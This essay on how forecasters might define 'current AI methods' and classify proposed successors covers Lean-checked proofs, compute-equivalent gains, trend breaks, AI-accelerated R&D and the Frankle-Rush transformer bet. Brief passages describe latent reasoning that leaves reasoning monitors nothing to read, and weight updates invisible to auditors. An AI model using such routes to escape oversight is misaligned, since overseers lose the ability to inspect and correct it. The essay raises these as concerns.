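| Broad | Yes | Its ability came mostly from large-scale learning |
| Middle | Yes | A deep network supplied most of the machine's share of the ideas |
| Narrow | Probably | Claude is a pretrained and tuned language model, though Anthropic doesn't publish its full design |
| A language model without outside software | No | Lean checked the proof |

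Removing Lean would have had different effects on finding the proof and on getting people to accept it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, which nobody could have checked by hand in a week. Lean was therefore indispensable if a forecast required a proof that experts accepted by the end of November. If the forecast required only a correct argument, Claude and Alpöge might have managed without Lean, although they would probably have left more mistakes in it. A fairer experiment would give Claude some easier unsolved problems, with and without Lean, and ask mathematicians to grade the arguments.

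Within days, the proof was much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed Rubinstein's checks. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and the argument might be more manageable to write without Lean in a later attempt.

For a forecast about AGI, it matters most how the system performs without the mathematician. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and points to Alpöge's extensive guidance. Other recent results needed much less guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* comparison summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,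 checked in Lean*. Neither Alpöge's guidance nor OpenAI's results show how far Claude would have got on the Riemann hypothesis without an expert. Researchers can't easily find out now, because later models may learn the published proof during training.

Human help affects whether current methods are sufficient, but not whether Claude was built with current methods. Suppose Ruth and Karim had agreed on "an AI system proves the Riemann hypothesis" as their test. They could agree that Claude with Lean belonged to the 2026 paradigm and still disagree about whether it had passed. They would have needed to specify how much expert guidance was allowed.

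### What was in use on the forecast's date

A tool counts as part of "current methods" only if developers were already using it with leading models when the forecaster made the forecast. If a tool only had to exist, almost any combination would count, since most inventions have old parts. For example, Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), but in 2018 nobody had a language model that could write long proofs in it.

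| Addition to a language model | In use in 2018? | In early 2023? | In December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code that the model writes | No | Mostly in research | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Writing millions of lines of Lean | No | No | Yes |

The same system can therefore be new relative to one forecast and current relative to another. Marcus can fairly call Claude Code a different approach from the one Hinton defended in 2018. But he can't use it to refute a December 2026 forecast that current methods will be enough, because Claude Code was already one of those methods when the forecast was made.

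The date also helps with tools that nobody has invented yet. Suppose Lantern passes Ruth and Karim's test in 2029 using a planning program its engineers first wrote in 2028. They should run the test again without the planner. If Lantern still passes, the planner doesn't affect their bet. If it fails and the planner consists of hand-written rules, Karim has a strong claim that the methods of 2026 weren't enough. If the planner is instead a deep network trained by gradient descent, Ruth wins under the middle definition, but Karim could still argue under the narrow one that the planner isn't a language model.

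## Measuring whether an advance breaks with earlier progress

Running Lantern again without its planner would show whether it needed the planner to pass one particular test. Researchers can also measure how much an advance improved on earlier systems, and whether the old ways of predicting and building AI still work on it. These measurements can put numbers on vague words such as "most", and a forecaster can use them to check whether her trend still holds. They can't replace a definition, because the size of an improvement doesn't show how much the design changed.

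### How much computation an innovation saves

Suppose an old training method needs computation *C* to reach a certain loss, and a new one reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*. The number *f* is the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers find out which innovations produced a gain by removing or replacing them one at a time, retraining the model, and comparing how much computation each version needs to reach the same loss.

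*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of progress in language models, following an earlier estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In a small transformer, most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM (long short-term memory, the standard recurrent network before the transformer), improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so multiplying published gains in this way may greatly overstate the total.

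Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computation used in 2023, they estimated three gains:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
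- 3.7-fold from the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022, which trains a network of a given size on more text
- 2.6-fold from everything else.

These gains multiply to roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first accounts for 72% of the total and the first two together for 88%. The Chinchilla recipe changed no part of the network, and nobody would call it a new paradigm, yet it saved more than any single component tested.

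An innovation's value can grow with scale because of how loss falls as computation rises. For a given method, the loss above an unavoidable minimum is roughly *a* × *C*^(−*α*). If the new method follows *b* × *C*^(−*β*), setting the two losses equal gives:

*f*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

Here *k* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If *β* is larger, the gain keeps growing as *C* increases. LSTMs and transformers had clearly different exponents, plausibly because a recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a summary of limited size, which hurts performance more as the rest of the model improves.

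The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the measured gaps. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so extrapolating to the scale of 2023 turns a small error in either exponent into a large one. Engineers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. The study covers only the period before reasoning models. Even if its figures are exactly right, the biggest gain came from a change that counts as a break under the narrow definition but not under the middle one.

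### A tenfold saving that becomes a hundredfold

Suppose Ruth and Karim agree that a new training method breaks with the past if it cuts computation at least 30-fold. The usual estimate is that the computation needed halves every eight months, so a 30-fold cut equals a little over three years of ordinary progress. A company then announces a method that cuts computation 10-fold on a training run that would take 10¹⁸ operations with the old method, and 100-fold on one that would take 10²⁴. If the saving follows a power law between those two sizes, it grows as the sixth root of the old method's computation.

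| Old method's computation | New method's computation | Saving | At least 30-fold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10-fold | No |
| 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 32-fold | Yes, just |
| 10²⁴ | 10²² | 100-fold | Yes |

Ruth tests the method at the smallest scale on a university's computers and finds no break with earlier progress, while Karim uses the company's largest run and finds one. Both have measured correctly, but the answer depends on scale and changes at about 7 × 10²⁰ operations.

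They would also have to say which method's computation they are holding fixed. The hundredfold saving compares an old run of 10²⁴ operations with a new run of 10²². If the company instead spends 10²⁴ operations on the new method, and the same curve continues, the old method would need about 2.5 × 10²⁶ to match it, a 250-fold saving.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of training mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token, with more computation every year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always about twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate relative to the transformer is zero. A question-writer should therefore name a reference method from December 2026, a scale, and the run whose computation is fixed.

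She could avoid choosing a scale by comparing exponents. In the example, the new method's exponent is 1.2 times the old one's, so she would call the advance a break at every scale. But exponents are hard to compare across laboratories. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their transformers, while the Chinchilla researchers had measured 0.154 using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. One team would have to test both methods on the same data to detect a difference of 20%.

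### When the pace changes

To look for a break in a trend, analysts fit one straight line to past results, then two lines that meet at a bend, and check whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a new record. The bend fit best at 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record rose by 8.3 points per year. After it, the record rose by 15.5 points per year, which is 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio.

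OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and the 90% interval for the date of the bend ends in August. Reasoning models could still explain the bend, because the method forces the two lines to meet, and a sudden jump followed by faster growth will make the meeting point earlier.

If reasoning models caused the change, we should expect the trend to bend before o1. In a rough calculation with Epoch AI's later figures, the bend would come about eight months earlier. The record rose 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-mini in September. Non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year, which accounts for 1.4 of those points and leaves a jump of 5.2. Reasoning models then improved by 14 points a year. Lines with those two slopes, 5.2 points apart in September, would have crossed in January 2024.

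Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drops the requirement that the lines meet. It compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early results and testing it on later ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, showing a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of task. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, including some with no single break.

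Even a clear bend isn't enough to identify its cause. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation at run time and long reasoning texts within the same few months. The choice of scale is also partly arbitrary, and a different one could make the bend sharper or remove it. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same size as the step from 85 to 100. By the middle definition, o1 still belongs to the current paradigm, even though the pace of progress changed.

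A more recent speed-up may have come mostly from AI's help with research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

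METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused Anthropic's speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Researchers who get more done each month may still be building the same kind of system, so such a doubling is no evidence of a new paradigm, though it doesn't rule one out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

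Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reached a different conclusion about the company's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research. The next month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and speed of recent releases, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The two statements are in tension but may both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and a company can release models more often without making faster progress over the year. Epoch AI adjusts for this in its analysis.

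Developers can also change a method with no visible effect on the pace of progress. Alibaba moved from full attention in Qwen3 to a hybrid design in Qwen3.5, a change that determines whether some forecasters call the model a transformer. On Epoch AI's index, the best Qwen3 model scored 144.8 in July 2025, and a large Qwen3.5 model scored 147.2 in February 2026. The gain was 2.4 points in almost seven months, while the record for all developers rose by about eight. The uncertainty ranges of the two Qwen scores overlap, and the index alone would not have revealed the change in design.

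Dosi expected most new paradigms to come with a bend in the trend of progress. A bend is therefore a good reason to inspect a system's design, but it is not enough to decide whether the system belongs to a new paradigm.

### What carries over to the new system

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend may care more about whether her old tools still work after a jump than about the size of the jump. She can check four of these tools: scaling laws, training code, chips and staff skills.

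To compare scaling laws, a forecaster needs small versions of the old and new systems at several sizes, trained on the same data. If the new curve has the same slope as the old one, she can shift her forecast and keep extrapolating. Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer and found almost the same slope. They did find a change in slope between LSTMs and transformers.

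A scaling law can also fail because researchers measured it badly. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between larger networks and more text. The Chinchilla researchers replaced it two years later, and others traced the error partly to the small size of the original models and to parameters left out of the count. Both groups were training transformers, so a forecaster in 2022 would have been wrong to conclude from the rule's failure that the paradigm had changed.

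It is easier to measure how well existing chips suit a new system. Suppose a data centre runs at 40% of its theoretical peak speed on models from 2026 and at 30% on Lantern. It keeps three quarters of its useful speed. But this wouldn't prove that Lantern belongs to the current paradigm, because the same chips can suit two paradigms equally well. Engineers designed graphics processors for drawing images, and the chips turned out to be good at training deep networks. Training code is weak evidence for the same reason, since one software library can run many kinds of network and an evolutionary search could use it too.

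A method can seem flawed when the people using it lack the skill to make it work. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates slopes from small batches of data, once the batches exceeded 128 examples. Other researchers have reported that, with the right settings, plain stochastic gradient descent performs almost as well as Adam, the more elaborate version that most developers use. If Lantern's rivals fail to reproduce it in their first month, they may just have the settings wrong. How long they eventually take to reproduce it is better evidence than whether their first attempts succeed.

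### Tracing a system's ancestry

An investigator can also trace a system's origins by listing the papers its builders cite, the code they reused and any trained weights they started from, then doing the same for those sources. This could show where Lantern branches off from Alexander's tree of discoveries.

Counting citations would be misleading, because researchers cite the methods they replace as well as the ones they build on. *Attention Is All You Need* compared the transformer with the recurrent translation systems it beat. If Lantern's technical report cited 100 papers and 70 were about transformers, the investigator would have to check how many of the 70 described parts used in Lantern and how many were cited only to compare scores. The builders might also leave out sources they don't want to disclose.

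Classifying designs by ancestry can separate ones that compute the same function, such as linear attention and some state-space layers. It can also group together designs that work differently, such as Brumby and the transformer that supplied most of its weights.

Inherited weights are the most useful part of the record because they show how a system acquired its ability. If Lantern's builders took 80% of its weights from a language model pretrained on text and then trained the whole network on video, that history would be directly relevant to the narrow definition, which includes pretraining on text. The investigator would still need to know how much the video training changed those weights.

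### Weighing the evidence under each definition

| Evidence | Broad: learning and search | Middle: deep networks and gradient descent | Narrow: transformer language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of gains | Low | Medium | High |
| Break in trend | Low | Low | Low |
| Carry-over | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Lineage | Low | Medium, for training records | Medium to high, for inherited weights and training records |

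Attribution deserves the most weight under the narrow definition because an experimenter can use it to test how much the system depends on attention, and so whether its core is still a transformer. Under the middle definition, she could similarly swap gradient descent for the new learning rule. In both cases, which part produced the gain matters far more than the size of the gain. Under the broad definition, attribution matters little because almost any gain in efficiency fits within the current paradigm.

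Carry-over is most useful for the middle definition. If a scaling law fitted to earlier deep networks accurately predicts a new system's performance, that modestly supports calling it the same kind of system. The support is weaker under the narrow definition, because Brumby kept much of a transformer's training even after its softmax attention was removed. Training records can show directly that gradient descent set the weights or that pretraining used text, so they should count for more than any similarity between scaling curves.

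A forecaster who cares only about dates can reverse much of this order, because a change in the rate of progress matters to her however the definitions classify the advance. A score 28 points above today's record is two years away at 14 points a year and one year away at twice that rate, whether or not the model that reaches it is a transformer.

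## Classifying proposed successors before they arrive

Several groups have published designs that they expect to replace today's language models. A forecaster in December 2026 can apply the broad, middle and narrow definitions to those designs before the systems exist to be measured and before anyone has a success to defend.

### Language models that learn, reason or write differently

Engineers who want a model to keep learning after release, as Lantern does, have to deal with catastrophic forgetting, because an update that stores something new also changes weights that older knowledge depends on. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests whether Qwen3 models taught twenty facts in sequence can still use the earlier ones. Some facts no longer showed in a model's behaviour but still affected the probabilities it assigned. *CLaaS* (2026) applies reinforcement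 learning to a deployed model's own work, replaying stored experiences so that the model learns more from each one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found in tests that this kind of online reinforcement learning coped best with facts that had changed, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

A language model that learns this way still meets the middle definition, because gradient descent makes the changes. Two variants are a problem for the safety engineer, because an auditor who compared files would find no difference even though the system had learned something. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from feedback with frozen weights, so whatever they learn has to be stored outside the network. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes letting a model update its weights only in ways that leave the released file unchanged, because benchmark reports, safety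 reviews and sign-offs all refer to one exact set of released weights.

Latent reasoning changes what happens between the question and the answer. Today's reasoning models turn each step into a token before taking the next one. A latent reasoning model feeds its internal vector straight back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the step as

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the vector the transformer produces at step *t*, *e*ₜ₊₁ is its next input, and *g* either leaves the vector alone or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to writing text. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta developed in 2024, trains a model to do this by gradually replacing written steps with vectors.

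Latent reasoning is still at an early stage. Existing methods typically use only about ten latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), whereas o3 produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt on the ARC puzzles. Most studies used small models, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 billion parameters as large. All three definitions would include a latent reasoner, because it is a transformer pretrained on text and then tuned. But monitors that read a model's reasoning would have no text to check, and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) warns that latent vectors are hard to supervise, inspect or correct.

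A diffusion language model can start with a row of blanks and fill in several at once over a number of passes, using the context on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. It learns to do this by restoring hidden tokens in its training text. Google showed an experimental model of this kind in 2025, and *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge* (2026) cites another, LLaDA2.0, whose developers scaled it up to 100 billion parameters. How much compute these models need for training is an open question, and *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines one earlier estimate. A diffusion model built on a transformer still meets the narrow definition, which doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes. Calling it a new paradigm requires an even narrower definition of the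 current one, such as "predicts the next token".

### LeCun's world models

LeCun objects that language models can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, as Kahn reported from Davos. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) builds one step by step. An encoder turns the visible part of an image into vectors, and a predictor uses them to guess the vectors for a hidden part. The predictor doesn't have to guess the pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf.

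The method can reach zero error without learning anything. Suppose the correct vector is (2, 1) and the predictor guesses (1, 1), which is a squared error of 1. An encoder that turned every image into (0, 0) would reduce the error to zero. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by requiring the vectors to follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. Its model also learns to propose actions and can plan by predicting the result of each. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. That is fast progress on robot control, but it doesn't yet extend to anything close to the full range of human work.

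LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). A JEPA trained only on video, like any other deep network trained that way, meets every definition of the current paradigm except the narrow one.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, both want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, but they differ in how far they depart from current practice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and wants to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. News coverage up to September described its money, staff and chips, but no finished system. The chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, running in Google's cloud, according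 to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, so at least some of today's infrastructure seems to carry over.

Sutton left another start-up in July to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. He called deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two describe their target as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation can prevent forgetting. This algorithm keeps ordinary backpropagation and regularly resets a few little-used units to new random weights. If Oak Lab's agent worked mainly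 that way, it would still meet the middle definition, despite Sutton's criticism of deep learning.

The 20 watts could even put Oak Lab's agent outside the broad definition, which requires large amounts of computation. Over a year, 20 watts comes to 175 kilowatt-hours, which a single 700-watt AI chip uses in ten and a half days. That much energy would power only a tiny training run on today's chips, but it might power an enormous one on hardware as efficient as a brain, so a judge would have to count operations rather than measure energy.

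### Program search guided by a network

Chollet wants AI to write a new program for each new problem. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which a deep network learns reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and stores them in a library. For each problem, the network identifies promising pieces, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. Useful new pieces are added to the library.

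The network narrows the search because there are quickly too many possible programs to search blindly. A library of 100 pieces allows a trillion programs of six steps (100⁶). If the network can narrow each step to five candidates, the search has to try only 15,625 (5⁶). Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is working on this design. Whether it fits the middle definition depends on whether the network or the search supplies most of the ability, and people could reasonably disagree about that until somebody tests each part without the other.

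*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) shows how far search can go without a neural network. Its program, AlexNot, solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles o3 attempted, using 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. AlexNot is a rare example of a system outside even the broad definition, because it uses so little computation and relies on hand-designed pattern-matchers. Combined with a purely neural system, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

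### Training without backpropagation

Some researchers want to replace backpropagation, partly because the brain doesn't seem to use it and partly because it wastes memory, since each layer has to hold its intermediate results until the error signal has come back through every later layer. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts a 24-layer transformer into two or four modules and lets no gradient pass between them. Each module predicts the next token and learns from its own error. To keep the modules consistent, *SOLO* has them all predict through a copy of the last module's output weights.

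At 2 billion parameters, the version with two modules averaged 45.8% on six tests and the version with four averaged 45.3%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary backpropagation. The training text was only 15 billion tokens, far less than leading models use. Yin and colleagues correctly call their method an alternative to backpropagation, but gradient descent still sets the weights inside each module, so the model stays within the middle definition.

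Evolution strategies are harder to classify. They change the weights at random and keep moving towards the changes that score better. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that they now compete with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, for tuning language models, though they cause more forgetting. Some versions estimate the same slope that backpropagation calculates, although people often call the method gradient-free. For example, with a single weight *w* = 2 and a reward of −(*w* − 3)², nudging *w* up to 2.1 gives a reward of −0.81, and nudging it down to 1.9 gives −1.21. The difference is 0.40 across a gap of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 2, the same as the derivative.

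Brain-like designs raise the same difficulty. In equilibrium propagation, a network settles into a stable state, a small push moves it towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the difference between the two states. If the push is small enough, the changes match those of gradient descent. *PotentialEP* (2026) uses the method to train image generators on CIFAR, a dataset of tiny images, so it is far from competing with language models. *The Price of Locality* (2026) examines why another brain-like method, Forward-Forward, still does worse than backpropagation.

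### Methods that AI systems discover

AI systems might also invent the next paradigm. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, tested this by giving coding agents six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs. They described each method as a list of choices, one for each part of the method. Nearly half of the agents' methods made all the same choices as a method that people had already published, and over 70% differed from a published method by at most one choice. In 10 of 72 runs, an agent matched or beat the best human result.

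They found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fell inside the space of human designs. That figure probably understates the agents' originality, because any new choice for an existing part was added to the space and so counted as inside it. The agents also had only a day on a single older chip, and the models behind them, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the best. Still, other results also suggest that agents mostly recombine known parts. The winning designs in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026), for example, are new sequences of known blocks, such as attention followed by wavelets. Most human progress along a trajectory works this way too, so these results say little about whether agents will produce a new paradigm.

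An advance's classification does not depend on whether a person or an AI invented it. If an AI agent finds a better kind of linear attention, the result is still a deep network.

### The proposals against the three definitions

The table classifies each approach as if it had developed into a system that could pass Ruth and Karim's test, except for AlexNot, which appears as it is.

| Approach | Broad | Middle | Narrow | Reason |
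|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that learns after release | Yes | Yes | Disputed | The narrow definition doesn't specify whether learning in use counts as tuning |
| Latent reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same kind of transformer leaves its steps unwritten |
| Diffusion language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | It is a text-trained transformer that writes in a different order |
| JEPA world model | Yes | Yes | No | It is a deep network that learns from video |
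| Ineffable's reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | This assumes deep networks like AlphaGo's and no pretraining on text |
| Oak Lab's agent | Disputed | Disputed | No | Its computation and its learning rule are both unknown |
| Chollet's guided program search | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | The search may supply most of the ability, and the guide may be a language model |
| SOLO, after tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradient descent sets the weights one module at a time |
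| Language model trained by evolution strategies | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Random trials may estimate a gradient without calculating it |
| Image or video network trained by equilibrium propagation | Yes | Disputed | No | Its updates only approximate gradient descent |
| Method found by an AI system | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | The answer depends on what the system finds |
| AlexNot | No | No | No | It uses hand-designed rules and very little computation |

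Several proponents of successors have left the current paradigm only if it is defined narrowly. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) fairly calls Silver's company an "anti-LLM" developer, but Google DeepMind gives AlphaGo as one of its main examples of the current paradigm. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July, but a JEPA is also outside only the narrow definition.

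The choice of definition would greatly affect a forecaster's score. Suppose a sceptic of language models gives a 5% chance that the first AGI will come from "current methods", and the first AGI is a JEPA. Under the narrow definition the answer is no, and the sceptic's Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025. Under the middle definition the answer is yes, and the score is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. A sceptic who shares LeCun's view but has to use the middle definition should forecast much higher than 5%.

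### Successors that start from a language model

Many successors will probably reuse today's models, because training from scratch is expensive. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) turned four existing language models into diffusion models in three to four hours each on a single rented chip. They froze every original weight and added new ones that make up 4.1% to 5.8% of the total. The converted models generate text in a new way but keep much of the originals' knowledge. *UNIFUSION* (2026) shows that such a conversion can work because, after a shift of one position, a model's prediction of the next token can serve as its prediction of a hidden token.

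Inherited weights matter more if the successor abandons text. Suppose a video world model started from the weights of a Claude model. Its builders could check whether it needed them by training a second copy from random weights on the same video. If that copy also passes the test, pretraining on text was only a convenience, and LeCun has a strong claim to be right. He doesn't have that claim if the copy fails, because the successor then depended on a language model.

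A language model may also help to build a successor without being part of it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the range of variations to try, and then a conventional search takes over. Case and Danger used Claude to help with their code and research, but AlexNot contains no neural network. It would be odd to call it a language model because Claude helped build it. A judge assessing an identity claim should look only at the finished system.

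Training data written by a language model is a less clear case, since it can carry over what the model knows. If 90% of a successor's training data came from a language model, the successor would be close to a distilled copy, whatever its architecture. A question-writer could set a limit on such data, such as half of the total. Sutton would presumably accept a strict limit, because he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

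Whether current methods are sufficient for AGI is harder to judge here than whether the new system belongs to the current paradigm. Suppose a 2026 language model invents an evolutionary method and writes all the code for it, and the result is AGI. The AGI is outside the middle definition, but an optimist could fairly say that current methods were enough to produce it. Ruth and Karim would need to have agreed beforehand whether a system built with current methods must pass the test itself or only produce a system that does.

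### Facts still missing

Four of the disputed entries, and the one for Ineffable, can't be classified with confidence until their builders release more information:

- **Learning after release.** The builders would need to disclose which rule changes the weights and how the system performs when they reset it to its released state. If it still passes the test, a judge can ignore the later learning.
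- **Ineffable.** It matters whether training starts from random weights or from a language model, and whether a deep network makes most of the decisions.
- **Oak Lab.** A judge would need the number of operations the agent performs while it learns, and its full learning rule.
- **Guided program search.** Ndea would have to say what kind of network guides the search, and publish results with the guide removed and with the search removed.
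- **Methods found by AI.** Nobody can classify these until there is a method to look at.

People can know exactly how evolution strategies and equilibrium propagation work and still disagree about whether they count as "gradient descent", so more facts wouldn't settle these entries. The question-writer can settle them today by adding "including methods that only estimate the gradient" or by explicitly excluding such methods.

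## Writing the forecasting question and resolving it

In 2022 two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on the future of the transformer without adding such clauses. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies their bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on 1 January 2027 in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". A trader who followed the market's link to the bet's website found no further details.

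Rush explained his side in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small lab could still invent something radically new. Even then he expected to lose, because companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead and can't risk big design changes.

The proposition doesn't list the benchmarks, define "Transformer-like" or name a judge. When the podcast's host asked whether a diffusion model made of transformer blocks would count, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to ask Frankle. When a Manifold trader asked about mixture-of-experts models, Rush ruled that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids like Jamba, but only other traders answered.

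Frankle was no more precise. In *Jonathan Frankle*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, he said the bet was about whether transformers would still be the "go to way" to train language models in five years or so. That depends on what most people use, and a hybrid could top most benchmarks while most people still trained ordinary transformers. In 2023, on the podcast Latent Space, a colleague told him that the bet depended on what counts as attention. Frankle, who had just said he couldn't wait to collect, wondered aloud whether even a plain, fully connected network was a transformer with very simple attention, and added that Rush had "better be very generous".

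With less than four weeks to go, Frankle looks likely to win. Huxiu's Chinese-language report on a transformer co-inventor's move to OpenAI, *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), describes almost all mainstream models as based on the transformer. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) credits attention with underpinning the current AI revolution. But *Attention Is All You Need* presented the transformer as "based entirely on attention". Taken literally, that description excludes the mostly recurrent hybrids that Raschka describes in *Hybrid attention*.

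The choice of benchmarks could matter too. Ai2, a research institute, compared its Olmo Hybrid model with a transformer and found the hybrid better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, but almost no better at predicting words that repeat something earlier in the text. Benchmarks with many copying tasks would therefore suit Frankle better than benchmarks without them.

### Two prices for nearly the same question

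The users will_aldred and elifland posted a close copy of the bet to Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and compete for accuracy without staking money. Metaculus forecasters have been far more confident than Manifold's traders.

| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% (13 people) | |
| 2025 | 90% (16 people) | 56% in August (126 people) |
| 2026 | 98% in November (20 people) | 64% in April (129 people) |

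The dates explain some of the latest gap. Manifold's price rose by eight points in the eight months before April 2026, and at that pace it would have reached about 71% by November. But the gap was also 34 points in 2025, so the dates probably aren't the main cause.

Metaculus had the smaller crowd, and twenty people can easily share a mistake, so a shortage of participants would be a better reason to doubt its 98% than Manifold's 64%. Still, Metaculus gave a range of 80% to 96.5% in 2025, and even the lower end was far above Manifold's price.

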